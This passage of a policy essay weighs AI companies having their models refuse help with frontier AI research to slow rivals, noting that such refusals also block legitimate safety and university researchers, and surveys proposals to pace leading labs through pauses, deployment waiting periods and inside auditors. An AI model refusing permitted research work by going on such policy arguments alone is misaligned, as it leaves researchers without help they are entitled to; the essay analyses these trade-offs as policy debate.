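Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 was meant mainly for Chinese labs, but *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fiercest complaints came from Western researchers. A safety researcher who wants to find out whether a training method makes models deceptive has to train some models with it, and so asks many of the same questions as a competitor. University researchers would have the same problem.

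A company that withholds AI help could exempt researchers it approves. That would help well-known institutions more than unknown students, and it would let the company choose who gets to study its field.

Power could also become more concentrated. IFP worries that a growing gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's could give the company great economic power or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative. According to CNAS (2026), a monopoly at any level of the AI industry could leave the government dependent on a company too big to fail, but a market with many suppliers makes it harder to control who gets powerful AI.

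A coalition of Silicon Valley technology companies has made a similar argument in defence of open-weight models, CEPA reports. It argued that putting advanced abilities behind a few closed systems creates single points of failure. Its members presumably have commercial reasons to say so, but they have a point. If three companies decide who may get help with building AI, a mistake or an abuse at one of them affects a third of the supply.

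Finally, refusals could strengthen the rivals they are supposed to hold back. Customers who can't rely on a closed model will spend their money on open-weight ones, or work harder to improve them. Chip controls seem to have had a similar effect. Brookings describes Chinese labs working hard to get more out of limited computing power, while their government tries to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home.

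This is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that denial backfires overall. Chinese labs would have wanted efficient models anyway, and they are still short of chips. The risk is probably greater for AI help than for chips, because a good open-weight assistant is already available, while there is no good Chinese substitute for the best American chips.

### The case for buying time

Even a short delay can be worthwhile if someone can use the extra time. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States should tighten controls on computing power and disrupt distillation while it could still secure a commanding lead. Anthropic thought such a lead would also help efforts to engage with Chinese experts on AI safety. It would be expected to favour policies that benefit it, but that doesn't affect whether the argument about time is sound.

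For example, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to make wide use of a model with Claude Mythos's cyber abilities by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. Another 1.2 months would extend that time by about 30%, giving defenders longer to find and fix flaws in the software that power stations and hospitals depend on.

But IFP says that restricting closed American models reduces the risk only temporarily, and that AI's cyber abilities double roughly every five months. So defenders would need to repeat the effort for each new generation of models. If the leading labs spent the extra time making their models more powerful, the followers would eventually have something more dangerous to copy.

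### Slowing the leaders instead

One response to that last problem is to slow the leading developers instead of withholding AI help from the followers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tentatively propose four ways for the US government to do this. They write for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A looser rule would make each company use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work that it must publish. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it.

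All four would apply to a handful of known companies. Auditors working inside them could examine code and computing records, which would give them much more evidence than a filter gets from a stranger's single question. It would still be somewhat hard for assessors to tell when a company was using AI to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues also admit that estimates of risk are subjective, which could let a malicious or incompetent government misuse the system.

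The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal and less valuable ideas to steal. *America First*, a newsletter essay, makes the same argument and suggests that the United States might not need a treaty. The essay labels this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

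Without that measurement, it is hard to know how far to trust the argument. Pacing works better the more Chinese labs depend on American models. If Toner and Lambert are right that distillation is only part of the explanation, pacing would slow Chinese labs somewhat but not stop them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to combine the two approaches in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also wants laws that limit the speed of self-improving AI, while the United States keeps its export controls. He suggests, for example, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a new model to help develop a more capable one.

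*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes an initial wait of ten days before a lab uses a new model internally, possibly increasing to 90. The lab would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, then use the model only for safety testing until the wait ended. It could keep training the model in the meantime, partly because annawang worries that blocking training would cause progress to build up and then arrive all at once. Patel would also require the lab to release the model to the public at least 90 days before using it to build the next one.

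These rules could make refusals more useful than they are now. Under Patel's rule, outsiders would have a new model for three months before its own developer could use it for research. Under the nine-month rule, a Chinese lab could be getting help from this month's best American model while the company that made it could use only last winter's. Patel therefore accepts that public models might have to refuse to help with frontier AI research during the wait. The sellers would still have to recognise that research, and a Chinese lab would still have its own models, which might by then be newer than the ones American researchers were allowed to use.
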